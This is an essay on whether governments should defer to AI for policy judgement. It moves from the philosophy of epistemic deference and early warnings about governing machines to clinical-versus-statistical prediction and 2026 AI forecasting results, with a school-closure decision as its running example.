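# Deference to authority and the risk of ceding policy judgement to AI

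## What it means to defer on policy, and what could go wrong

Deference means accepting an answer because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. A patient who takes a tablet on a doctor's word defers, and so does a minister who adopts an adviser's forecast without examining the model behind it. Scholars and officials have argued since the 1920s about how far governments should rely on experts in this way. The arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) in government has added the worry that people long used to leaving hard questions to experts may begin to leave them to machines, and may in time lose the ability to judge those questions for themselves.

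Some deference is harmless. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to chatbots, gives the example of calculators, which people reasonably rely on for arithmetic because they understand well enough what a calculator can and cannot do. People have a much weaker understanding of most other things they take on trust.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that laypeople have no choice but to defer to experts. He starts with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needs its carburettor rebuilt. Given time and talent, he could check any one of them, but not all of them. Instead, a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a belief. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, and in particular whether the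 expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. The layperson may be unable to repeat that inquiry, assess it, or even follow it. Hardwig still counts the layperson's belief as rational, since otherwise the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be. He also argues that people who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than those who deferred.

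Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data for the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig did set limits on deference. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer on finding that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Where the best experts disagree, the layperson must suspend belief or choose on an admittedly nonrational basis. A minister often lacks the first option, since the schools will either open on Monday or not. Hardwig also confined his argument to propositions for which there is evidence. These include the claim that schools spread infection, but not obviously the claim that a term of lessons matters more than a given number of hospital admissions.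 In a footnote, Hardwig mentions that he had treated moral reasoning elsewhere as a dialogue among presumed equals. So the argument that nobody can avoid deferring applies to the factual side of policy, but does not by itself extend to value judgements.

Deference has a public downside even on factual questions. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, agrees that public decision-makers need expert testimony and rejects the demand that each of them master every complex field. But he points out that deferring to an authority tends to close off debate.

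### Being believed and being obeyed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. An epidemiologist's prediction that closing schools will slow an epidemic gives headteachers a reason to believe that it will, but doesn't oblige them to close their schools. If a minister orders the closures, headteachers have to comply even if they think the prediction is wrong. Much of the trouble with deference on policy comes from confusing the two kinds of authority and assuming that whoever knows most about the disease therefore has the right to decide whether schools close.

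Deference also varies in how much of a person's own thinking it displaces. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an order from a legitimate authority pre-empts a person's own reasons, replacing them instead of being weighed alongside them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether the same should hold for belief when the authority is a machine. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, users should set aside their own reasons and adopt the system's verdict, because mixing in a less reliable judge's opinion usually makes the result worse. Lange prefers a total evidence view, which treats the system's output as one strong reason among the user's others. On this view, the user holds back from deferring if the question lies outside the system's proven field, if the system shows bias or repeated errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if the user knows something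 the system has probably missed.

Lange calls both of these deference, but strictly only the first is. The second minister, who weighs the forecast alongside other evidence, is taking advice. The difference is hard to observe in practice because both ministers sign the same document.

### A minister decides whether to close schools

Suppose an epidemic is spreading and a minister must choose whether to close the schools. The choice involves four things: estimating how closure would change infections, weighing lost schooling against illness, making the decision, and answering for it afterwards. British ministers faced this choice in March 2020, and a public inquiry has since collected much evidence about how they made it.

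The estimate is naturally a job for experts. According to one party's submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) expected in March 2020 that having fewer pupils in school would help control the virus modestly at most. The Cabinet Office said in its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that a main reason for closing schools was the effect of open schools on transmission in the community. It added that by July, evidence had emerged that children spread the virus less than people had thought.

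AI can supply estimates too, and sometimes better ones. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that wrote its own programs to forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in the United States. Fourteen of these programs beat the official combined forecast, which pools the work of dozens of expert teams. But a minister needs more than a forecast. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary forecasting models estimate what is likely to happen, whereas policy depends on what would happen under each alternative. It pairs a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with a simulator that learns from past epidemics. The language model proposes measures, which can include school policies, the simulator projects their consequences, and the language model uses the results to make its next proposals. In simulations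 based on past COVID-19 and influenza data, the system cut cumulative hospitalisations by about 16% on average across six language models, and by 59% in the best case. These reductions could only be simulated, because a past epidemic can't be rerun under different policies.

Weighing the outcomes is a different kind of task, as some invented figures show. Suppose closing schools for six weeks would prevent 2,000 hospital admissions, and a million pupils would each miss six weeks of lessons. That is 3,000 pupil-weeks of lost schooling for every admission avoided. Two ministers can accept both figures and still disagree about whether avoiding an admission justifies losing that much schooling. If new evidence then halves the number of admissions prevented, the loss per admission avoided doubles to 6,000 pupil-weeks, and a minister who supported closure may change her mind without changing how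 much she values avoiding an admission. She should listen to an economist about how missed lessons affect later earnings and to a doctor about what a hospital stay involves, but neither can determine from the data how much schooling is worth giving up to avoid an admission.

In EpiWorld, people have to decide how much each outcome counts against the others. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected score on a goal they specify, such as the fewest hospitalisations, the lowest peak in demand for hospital care, or fairness between groups. If nobody includes lost schooling in the goal, the search won't count it when comparing policies.

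A language model can nonetheless weigh competing goals if someone asks it to. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, had a model play the mayor of a simulated city of a million people and set the level of business restrictions each week. The prompt told the model to value both public health and the economy, and to keep the city open when feasible, but left it to decide how to trade infections against closed businesses. Adding a paragraph about feedback in epidemics led the model to impose stricter restrictions earlier, which cut the year's infections by about a third in the simpler of two simulated worlds. The model's forecasts could be checked against later cases, but there is no such check on whether it struck the right balance.

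Human governments can also make decisions without weighing the consequences. *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a briefing from the Children's Rights Alliance for England (CRAE), says the inquiry found insufficient impact assessments and significant failures to anticipate harm to children. The inquiry also heard that the government began planning school closures only the day before it decided on them, BBC News reported in *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears*. A minister with so little time will be tempted to accept any ready answer, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

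Britain's formal position on who makes the decision is clear. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's report on political decision-making, describes the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's job as giving scientific advice to the Prime Minister and cabinet. The Government Office for Science (2024), which supports that adviser, told the inquiry that balancing competing considerations is the job of elected politicians, and that the slogan "following the science" is unhelpful so far as it hides this. The office had an interest in saying so because its own advice was under examination, but it described the roles correctly. An AI could draft the order, and might even estimate what most citizens would want. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* objects that democracy would still lack something, because it is also a process in which citizens decide together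 and can hold one another to account.

Spatola (2026), however, warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that an agency may keep a human reviewer while time pressure and convenience remove the conditions that person needs to judge anything. The minister would still sign, but without having made the judgement.

Someone must also answer for the decision. Gavin Williamson, education secretary at the time of the closures, told the inquiry in October 2025 that he regretted that schools had not closed sooner (BBC News, *Former education secretary expresses regret over school Covid policy*). Advisers answer for the quality of their advice. A forecasting program cannot lose office or give evidence under oath, so someone who relies on it has to answer in its place. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a case in which an American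 court took this view in May 2026. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had asked ChatGPT whether hundreds of humanities grants were related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and used its labels as grounds for cancelling more than 1,400 awards. The government argued that the exchange had only provided context. The court held the officials responsible because they had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

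### The concern as four claims

The worry about ceding policy judgement to AI joins four claims together:

1. People are used to deferring to experts, including on questions that turn on values.
2. AI takes the expert's place, so that people give its answers the standing they once gave to a specialist's.
3. Decisions then pass to AI, in practice if not in law.
4. The ability to judge fades through disuse, which makes the transfer hard to reverse.

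Andrew Sorota's essay *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* is a recent statement of all four. The magazine *Noema* had published it by 16 October 2025, when RealClearBooks (2025) linked to it. Sorota is head of research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He argues that representative democracies already run on a "paradigm of deference", in which citizens state their preferences every few years and leave daily decisions to elected officials, regulators and technical experts. He accepts that deference is often sensible, and that neurosurgeons should make neurosurgical decisions. But he objects that the habit carries over to moral questions and questions about who gets what. In his account, AI then takes on the role of experts while appearing more neutral. Its recommendations become the default and later the rule, and the officials who could overrule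 them seldom do, partly because they have forgotten how. Sorota fears that citizens will be out of practice at governing themselves by the time the stakes are highest. He thinks better explanations from AI would not solve this, because people would still have no one to confront and no way to contest the result. He wants AI to support public deliberation instead, for instance in citizens' assemblies.

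Sorota's "paradigm" is loose because it covers different kinds of behaviour. A voter who leaves school closures to an elected minister accepts the minister's right to decide but may doubt the minister's judgement, whereas someone who defers to an epidemiologist believes what the epidemiologist says. Sorota also counts people who abstain from voting out of apathy as deferring, although they may not have accepted anyone's answer. His evidence for the later steps is suggestive at best. He cites a Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary above their search results opened fewer links, which is very different from handing over a public decision. He also compares the future citizen with Soviet citizens who struggled to take part in public life when Gorbachev opened it up.

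The essay also treats the claims as a single progression, though each could be true or false independently of the others. Someone may trust their doctor but refuse a machine's opinion, or turn to a chatbot because they distrust officials. Research on users is mixed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites one study of users in India who often took AI judgements as correct whatever the stakes, and another that found relationships with AI ranging from treating it as a tool to not using it at all. Decisions can also pass to a machine without any public deference, because a ministry with a backlog wants to save money. Sorota's own example of the Dutch benefits scandal fits that pattern better than it fits a story about trusting citizens. A minister may also rely on an AI forecast every week and still use her own judgement to decide.

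The loss of human judgement can also happen separately from the transfer of decisions to AI. Social Europe's *AI’s Real Danger Is What It Does Well* describes institutions that adopt AI as a productivity tool and then cut the junior posts in which staff once practised judgement. That loss can begin before anyone lets the system decide anything. The essay warns that such an institution eventually cannot produce a briefing or a ruling without the system, and has too few people left who could catch its errors. Nobody notices because output holds steady. The essay notes that airlines keep their pilots flying by hand for this reason. A ministry whose staff occasionally worked through a school-closure decision without the system might hand over many decisions and still be able to take them back.

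## Rule by experts and the first warnings about governing machines, 1922 to 1980

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the case for relying on experts in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). He argued that people act on the pictures of the world in their heads, and that for distant matters such as tariffs or foreign wars, those pictures come from scraps of news and stereotypes. He did not expect more schooling to help much, because new problems would arise faster than teachers could explain them. Lippmann counted himself among the uninformed because, although public affairs were his profession, he could not find the time to do what democratic theory expected of an ordinary citizen.

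As a remedy, Lippmann proposed a permanent research staff for each of the ten departments in the American cabinet, with secure funds and life tenure so that officials could not pressure the researchers. They would establish the facts, but officials would still make the decisions. He thought an expert's influence depended on keeping those jobs separate and on not caring, as an expert, what the officials chose. The public would step in only when the people directly involved disagreed, and would then back one side. Since voters could not judge the substance of the dispute, they would rely on outward signs, such as whether a party was willing to let others examine its claims. Hardwig's layperson, who has reasons to trust an expert without having the expert's reasons, is in much the same position.

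The philosopher John Dewey called *Public Opinion* perhaps the most effective indictment yet of democracy as people then understood it. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he accepted much of its argument. He defined a public as everyone whom other people's dealings affect indirectly but seriously, and he thought that in an industrial society such people could hardly find one another, let alone act together. But he denied that experts could take the public's place. The person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, he argued, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Experts who did not hear from the public would lose touch with its needs and develop interests of their own. In Dewey's view, citizens had to be able to judge what research meant for their common concerns, but they did not have to carry it out themselves.

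Dewey's argument that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches is weaker than it looks. An epidemiologist cannot tell from infection data how six weeks without school affects a family with one laptop, but a survey could find out, and Lippmann's researchers could run it without asking parents to judge anything. Dewey's stronger point was that people work out what they need partly by arguing with one another. He valued majority rule largely for the discussion that must come before a vote. He also thought that people's competence depended on their circumstances, so better debate and freer inquiry would make them better judges, whereas Lippmann planned for a public that would stay much as it was. If Dewey was right, a public that leaves its questions to others loses both its say in the answer and a way of working out what it needs. However, he wrote little about the institutions that would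 produce better debate.

### The Technocracy movement and Eisenhower's warning

Howard Scott wanted to go much further than Lippmann. In 1932 he led a group at Columbia University that measured North American industry by its energy use and blamed the Depression on the price system. Under the programme he called Technocracy, engineers would run the continent's production, and citizens would receive energy certificates instead of money. Newspapers covered the idea heavily for a few months. Then reporters found that Scott had inflated his engineering credentials, Columbia ended its arrangement with the group in January 1933, and the movement split. Scott's own organisation lasted for decades but never came near power.

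The movement therefore gives no evidence of how engineers would govern, though it popularised the word "technocracy", which now means government by technical experts. Scott's energy accounts could show how much steel a plan required but not who should go without if there was too little, a gap that recurs in later schemes.

When President Dwight Eisenhower gave his farewell address in January 1961, scientists had offices in Washington, and he had appointed a full-time science adviser. The address is famous for its warning about the military-industrial complex, but Eisenhower also said that research had become costly and dependent on federal money, with hundreds of new electronic computers for every old blackboard. He feared that government funding would come to dominate scholars and that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He gave no example of a policy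 that scientists had captured, and his remedy was for statesmen to keep the various forces in balance. His worry differed from Dewey's because an elite can capture policy by lobbying officials even if the public doesn't defer to it.

### A machine for governing

The worry about rule by experts had already extended to rule by machines. On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and the paper's science columnist, about the new computers and *Cybernetics*, a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group that opposes rule by technology, reprints the article in full.

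Dubarle began with a computer that could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, which was less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed two days. He then asked whether a machine might gather data on production and markets, combine them with average human psychology and the measures a government could take, and find the most probable course of events. He suggested that such a machine might even cover the whole system of political decisions, and so make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians.

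He conceded that human affairs yield only probabilities, but pointed out that the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns already coped with a pilot who knew that someone was shooting at him. He argued that a machine could also, in principle, choose well, because governing resembles the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed, and a machine could play chess. He predicted that a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field. It could then make everyone else choose between ruin and co-operating with the plan, without using violence.

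Dubarle thought the most serious obstacle to a governing machine was that people react to what happens in the game and so change its rules. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election victory. He saw only two ways to make people predictable enough for such a machine. Skilled players could exploit the ignorance of the masses, or people could willingly defer to the decisions of one or a few privileged players for the sake of stability. Dubarle called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but he didn't derive it from a theorem, and it is better read as a shrewd guess. He suggested adding some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher to the teams working on cybernetics.

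Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the article at length and agreed with it about the anthropologists and the philosopher. He feared that one person or a small group would use the machine to increase their control over everyone else, though he thought it far too crude to take control by itself. He added that leaders could do much the same without a machine by adopting political techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if they had been conceived mechanically.

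Wiener thought that both sides in the Cold War already had a sort of governing machine. On each side, a machine-like group of men formed policy using a mechanical method drawn from the theory of games, though neither side had a single computer that made policy. He complained that Americans prized know-how and neglected "know-what", the ability to determine what their purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared about the mechanism rather than the music.

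Wiener did not rule out delegation, but he wrote that a person with a proper sense of danger would not hand a machine the choice between good and evil without continuing to accept full responsibility for that choice. This assumes that the person can still tell what the machine is doing.

### Weizenbaum on programs nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that this assumption had already failed. He was known for ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. He thought it solved a limited problem, but Angus notes in *Wisdom and Machines* (1979) that many people believed it solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language.

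Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, began by distinguishing programs that rest on a theory from programs that merely work. The chemistry program Dendral and the mathematics program Mathlab rested on theories. Unless Mathlab had a programming error, a user who thought its answer was wrong was disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics. But governments and armies also relied on enormous patchworks of techniques that programmers had strung together until they ran. Weizenbaum's examples were the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

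Teams built these systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time anyone used them. Officials were therefore making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly. Nobody could safely change the rules either, because altering a system without understanding it is very likely to break it. Meanwhile, other people's work came to depend on the systems, so nobody could abandon them.

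Policymakers still believed that they were asking and answering the questions, but in Weizenbaum's view they had abdicated to a technology they did not understand, and no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says". He compared this with his father's habit of invoking the highest authority by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author, infer the author's values and disagree, whereas the Pentagon's systems had in effect no author.

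Weizenbaum also thought that technology had begun to determine which questions people asked, and that whoever sets the question largely determines the answer. An ordinary person who heard about huge data banks might ask whether anyone needed them, whereas a technologist would ask how to make them safe.

The article has little evidence for the claim about officials. Weizenbaum named types of system but described no decision in which someone had followed one against their own judgement. The one incident he documented, the accidental destruction of 117 weather balloons in September 1971, came from a programming error. He also acknowledged that most of the harm computers might do depended more on the powers people attributed to them than on what anyone could make them do. He blamed this misplaced deference on his own profession's boasting and on the press.

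His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) added a moral argument. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) entry on the book summarises this argument as a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a form of computation, so a programmer can in principle turn it into a program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of things that have no mathematical form, such as emotions. In the school-closure case, finding the policy with the fewest hospital admissions is deciding, and weighing admissions against lost lessons is choosing.

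The distinction no longer describes well what machines can do. The language model that played a mayor in Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's simulation struck that kind of balance without a formula. But Weizenbaum's argument rested on what machines ought to do. In a passage that Berry (2023) quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, he granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and might even reach "correct" ones. He held that they ought not to be given such tasks, because they would always reach their answers on bases that no human being should be willing to accept. This will not persuade readers who care only whether a decision turns out well, but it carries more weight with anyone who thinks that a defendant is owed reasons another person could have acted on.

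### The replies of 1976

The book angered many of Weizenbaum's colleagues, and part of the quarrel took place by email between MIT and Stanford. The Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg called the book a mosaic of good analysis and "passionate pleading" in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. McCarthy (1976), the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in a draft review that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and then contradicted them.

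In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. But a computer would learn from different experiences from people's, so its intelligence would remain alien to some human concerns. The part of the exchange most relevant to policy was about a sentence in his book, which said that people who know who and what they are need not ask what they should do. McCarthy found this menacing because someone would have to judge who qualified, and that would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum answered that he had meant the opposite. People were constantly asking experts what to do, and he did not believe they needed expert guidance on moral questions.

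McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, accepted that Weizenbaum did not want to set himself up as a judge, but still thought such vague statements attracted would-be priests. He also narrowed his claim that science was the main source of knowledge, now calling it the main reliable source of general knowledge, and added that in some areas present theories might do worse than unguided common sense. He did not change his view on computers in government. If the Defense Department put wrong assumptions into a program and got wrong answers, he wanted to criticise the assumptions rather than rationality.

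That is a fair reply to anyone who objects to calculation itself. It does not address the patchwork programs, because nobody can criticise a wrong assumption until someone has found it.

Benjamin Kuipers, who worked at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, considered Weizenbaum's book shrill but tried to preserve its good points. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) wrote that statements about what to do rest on values, and that people who think value judgements trivial may come to believe that such statements follow directly from data. He agreed that a computer should not act as a judge or psychiatrist, but for the practical reason that those jobs require a culture in common with the client, which a computer would not have. He also proposed that a human is responsible for any act of a machine until someone knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.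 Kuipers thus treated responsibility as something people could assign, whereas Weizenbaum had described it evaporating, but his rule does not help the person who gets the blame to understand the program.

Bruce Buchanan of Stanford took up that problem in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had helped write Dendral, one of Weizenbaum's two examples of a program that people could understand. Buchanan pointed out that the argument, pushed to extremes, would rate the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program. He found it more credible that programs are more dangerous in the hands of poor managers than of competent ones. A competent manager, he wrote, understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it. He credited this test to Weizenbaum, who had given it only "obliquely".

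Buchanan also put a duty on programmers, arguing that a program is less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. He admitted that most programs fell short of this and that managers of many kinds had already given up some responsibility to technology.

His test is the most useful result of the quarrel because an outsider can apply it, by asking a minister why the forecast came out as it did and how often she has departed from one. Her answers distinguish deference from taking advice better than her signature does. Understanding a forecast isn't enough if she is unwilling to depart from it, and a manager who overrides a program without understanding it may just be stubborn.

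### Mowshowitz on experts, computers and welfare

A manager who passes Buchanan's test also needs the standing to overrule the program. In the public lecture *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, Mowshowitz (1977) argued that large organisations were taking that standing away. Abbe Mowshowitz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, began with experts. At the height of the controversy over the Vietnam War, he said, Americans heard that foreign policy required specialised knowledge and that the average citizen could not judge it intelligently. Debate moved from what the country should try to achieve to how to achieve it. Mowshowitz thought that the combination of power and technique intimidated people, and that this surely had something to do with their "disposition to defer to experts" on public policy. He admitted that the effect was hard to assess, and he cited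 no measurement of it.

Mowshowitz argued that computers extended what bureaucracies were already doing. Management theorists had modelled decision-making on science, as a process in which a manager looks for problems, designs possible solutions and selects the best. The model takes the goal as given, and Mowshowitz objected that one organisation's goals are then mistaken for those of society.

Mowshowitz used welfare to illustrate how a policy question becomes a technical one. Officials say they want reform. Because welfare is expensive and involves a lot of paperwork, they bring in computers, which are good at tracking transactions. They then concentrate on catching fraud and standardising reports, because the system can do those things, and stop asking what welfare is for. This can happen without anyone intending it. The system costs so much that officials are reluctant to dismantle it,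 and administrators gain a reason to ask for a bigger one. Mowshowitz drew on Ida Hoos's study of a failed attempt to apply systems analysis to welfare in California in the 1960s. He acknowledged that good systems might cut paperwork costs and give clients a better chance of receiving the benefits they were due. He could only guess at the effects on social workers.

In the lecture, Mowshowitz also made an early version of the claim that judgement fades through disuse. "Like motor skills, judgment is a capacity that must be cultivated", he said, adding that people with few opportunities for moral judgement may lose the ability. He cited studies that found that computers made middle managers' work more routine and reduced their autonomy. He expected organisations to first break complex decisions into simple parts, then replace skilled decision-makers with people and machines working under senior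 managers, and finally remove the people. He thought the drive to turn judgement into procedure would bring this about even without artificial intelligence, through ordinary record-keeping.

By 1980 similar worries had reached the French civil service. In a column for *Le Monde* that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint, Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the national school for senior officials, reported that France had 120,000 automated files on people and that the average citizen appeared in 200 of them. He wrote that governing machines made their owners more effective but no wiser, because people still had to think up the questions, and that hiding behind the machine was a way of giving up freedom. A law of January 1978 had already addressed part of the problem. It barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile, and barred officials from basing a decision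 on such a profile alone.

### What has happened since

Wiener expected chess programs to reach a high amateur level and possibly master level, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. He also believed that machines had so far failed to dominate people because they could not take into account the vast range of possibilities in human affairs. That weakness now offers less protection, since programs forecast hospital admissions better than teams of experts do. More computing power does not, however, remove the obstacle Dubarle described. If a government forecasts that infections will rise sharply in schools, parents may keep their children at home and so prove the forecast wrong.

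Kuipers thought it very unlikely that anyone could solve the problems of intelligence without a deep theory. Developers have since built language models without such a theory, by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improved. The programmers Weizenbaum described at least understood the parts they had written themselves, but nobody wrote the rules inside a language model. This opacity later became the starting point for arguments about whether rule by algorithm can be legitimate. Buchanan's hope for programs that explain themselves has been partly fulfilled. A language model will give reasons on request, but they may not be the reasons that produced its answer.

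Weizenbaum's argument about dependence has some support. In April 2020, as unemployment claims surged, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because old state systems still ran on it. The episode shows how long a government can depend on a program, though people who knew COBOL could still repair the systems.

His claim that no human is responsible any longer was too strong. In the American humanities grants case, the court held the officials responsible for relying on ChatGPT, much as Kuipers would have wanted, but only after they had cancelled the awards.

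Mowshowitz said that middle managers were disappearing as skilled craftsmen had, yet the number of managers in American workplaces kept growing for decades after his lecture. His claim about judgement is harder to test, because employment figures can't show whether people who remain in their jobs have become worse at making decisions. Testing it would require comparing how well they judge with and without practice.

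## When formulas beat experts, and when it is rational to defer, from 1954

Weizenbaum objected to using computers in psychiatry and the courts even if they reached correct answers. Researchers were studying a separate question, how often mechanical methods are correct, before electronic computers existed. Their findings remain the strongest argument for deferring to a machine.

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts made their own predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency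 of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of this kind.

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's background, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

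Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By clinical prediction he meant that a person thinks over the evidence and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table combines the evidence. The rule did at least as well as the people in every study. (Meehl had scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

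In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the exercise with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially outperformed people in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier, simpler count of the same literature, Grove and Meehl found that 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 were roughly ties, and 8 favoured the experts. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

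In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The eight studies in which the experts did better had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference to the results. Almost half the studies were ties, so the evidence that experts rarely beat formulas is stronger than the evidence that formulas beat experts. When the two are equally accurate, the formula can still be the better choice because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

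Grove and Meehl thought people often gave facts the wrong weight, and weighted the same facts differently from one case to the next. A formula at least applies the same weights every time. Even formulas with equal or randomly scrambled weights do remarkably well, which suggests that consistency accounts for much of formulas' advantage over experts.

Experts still had to supply the information that formulas used. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a simple sum of 30 ratings correctly predicted the outcome for 85% of the patients who did not improve, against 49% for the psychiatric staff. The ratings drew on the psychiatrists' own observations and included judgements as subjective as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character.

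Many clinicians replied that they used both formulas and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl objected that the two sometimes conflict. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that she will do badly, the school can't follow both predictions. It has to know which method is more often right when the two disagree.

### Diagnosis and forecasting in 2026

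AI systems in 2026 can gather much of the evidence themselves. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, which starts from a patient's first complaint and chooses what to ask and which tests to order. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians, who could use reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%. The tests MAI-DxO ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

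The journal's cases somewhat overstate the machine's advantage, because a generalist who saw such a case in practice would probably call a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still 33 percentage points. Both sets of cases were simulations built from records, so nobody had to examine a patient or notice something the record left out.

Forecasting is closer to what governments need. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual rankings,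 professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result from a test comparing AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells such people's forecasts, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It said that language models had not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it admitted the sample was small. It also cited the large lead of Metaculus's professionals, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Its better objection was that contest questions cover only the short term.

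### Why much of policy has no answer key

All these comparisons depend on someone being able to find out the right answer, because otherwise nobody could have known whether the formulas and bots were any good. A parolee either reoffends or doesn't, and a patient's record contains a final diagnosis. The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in its spring 2026 round were due to resolve between January and May of that year.

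A minister who closes schools never learns how many people would have fallen ill if she had left them open. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes several difficulties with questions of this kind, drawing on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year before the post, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask what will happen given some other event, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The people consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

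Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a minister who is deciding whether to close schools. Governments tend to close schools when an epidemic is already severe, so a forecaster who learns only that schools will close next month might predict more hospital admissions, although closing them would prevent some. The minister needs to know the effect of closure on an otherwise identical epidemic. An AI system can approximate this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing the ones that differ only in the policy. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The institute is trying to find out with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on.

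Forecasts of long-term effects are harder still to score, since a forecast of the children's earnings in 2060 can't be checked until 2060. A good record on one subject may also not carry over to another. The best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

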